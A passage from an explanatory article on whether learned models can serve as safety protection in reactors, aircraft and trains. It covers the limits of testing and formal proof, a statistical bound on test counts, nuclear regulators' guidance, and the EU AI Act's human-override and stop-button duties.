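A learned classifier has no such number. It may combine 20 readings, and two nearly identical sets of readings can produce different answers. If each reading could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 3 million years. Engineers also can't always say what the right answer is for each combination, which is often why they wanted a learned model.

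Mathematical proof can cover some of the gap. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of small neural networks intended for aircraft collision avoidance, such as that they would not order a turn when the other aircraft was far enough away. The same method found a case in which one network violated another property. But someone has to state a property precisely before a computer can prove it, and nobody has a precise definition of how a person on the track appears in a camera image.

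Testing on a sample is the other option. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, and its true chance of failure is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below p once that probability falls to 5 per cent, which requires about

n = 3/p

tests. Showing that a channel fails less than once in 100 demands takes about 300 successful tests. Showing that a whole system fails less than 4 times in a million takes 750,000. Before the Air Force adopted Auto GCAS, its test aircraft made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By this calculation, that supports a failure rate below about one in 560. The case for a lower rate has to come from understanding how the system works, which is much harder with a learned model.

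The tests must also resemble real emergencies, but serious reactor accidents are too rare to provide many examples. Simulated accidents depend on the assumptions of the people who wrote the simulator. Engineers may also have to repeat much of the work each time they retrain the model.

Four copies of one learned model would tend to make the same mistake on the same readings, so voting between them would not reliably catch it. A learned model would be more useful as one channel among others that work differently.

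Qantas 72 shows that fixed rules do not guarantee safety either. The aircraft's algorithm used only three angle readings and a short memory, yet experts missed the sequence of readings that made it fail. The difference is still large, though only one of degree, because investigators could read the algorithm, find the flaw and show that the new version removed it.

A learned model could reasonably have the power to stop a process but not to prevent a fixed limit from stopping it. If the model failed to detect a danger, the plant would be no worse protected than before, provided that its designers had not relaxed the fixed limits in reliance on the model. If the model detected a danger that did not exist, it would trip the plant needlessly. This arrangement works where a needless stop is cheap and safe, but not on an aircraft, or on a train in a tunnel. Many cars already use learned models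 to recognise pedestrians and apply the brakes, though only for a few seconds, and the driver can override them.

### What nuclear regulators have said

Nuclear regulators have been cautious about AI. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, published jointly by the Canadian, British and American regulators in September 2024, advises designers to begin with established safety engineering and to plan for the model's failure. Under this advice, how much scrutiny an application needs would depend on what its failure could cause and how much it can do without a person. A program that could trip a reactor, or decide not to, would rank far higher on both counts than one that helps staff search maintenance records.

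The NRC refused to list software among the features that make a plant self-reliant under Part 53. If ordinary software does not automatically qualify, a learned model is unlikely to, and a designer who proposed one would face all the testing difficulties described above.

### A right to override

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products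 covered by certain other EU safety laws.

The article seems to conflict with a protection designed to resist the operator. If operators could cancel a reactor trip triggered by a learned model, they could repeat the mistake that the operators at Three Mile Island made with the pumps.

The conflict is narrower than it looks. The Act's definition of AI does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it excludes an ordinary trip set point. Article 14 also does not apply directly to trains, aircraft or cars, which have their own safety laws, although the European Commission must take the article into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A stop button is compatible with hard protection if switching off the model trips the plant, as cutting the current to the rod latches does.

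The power to override an output is harder to reconcile. The Act requires measures that suit the risk, and the person who can override the system need not be the operator at the controls. A plant could let a supervisor bypass the model for a limited time under a written procedure, while preventing anyone from cancelling a trip that has already begun. No court has decided whether this would satisfy the Act.
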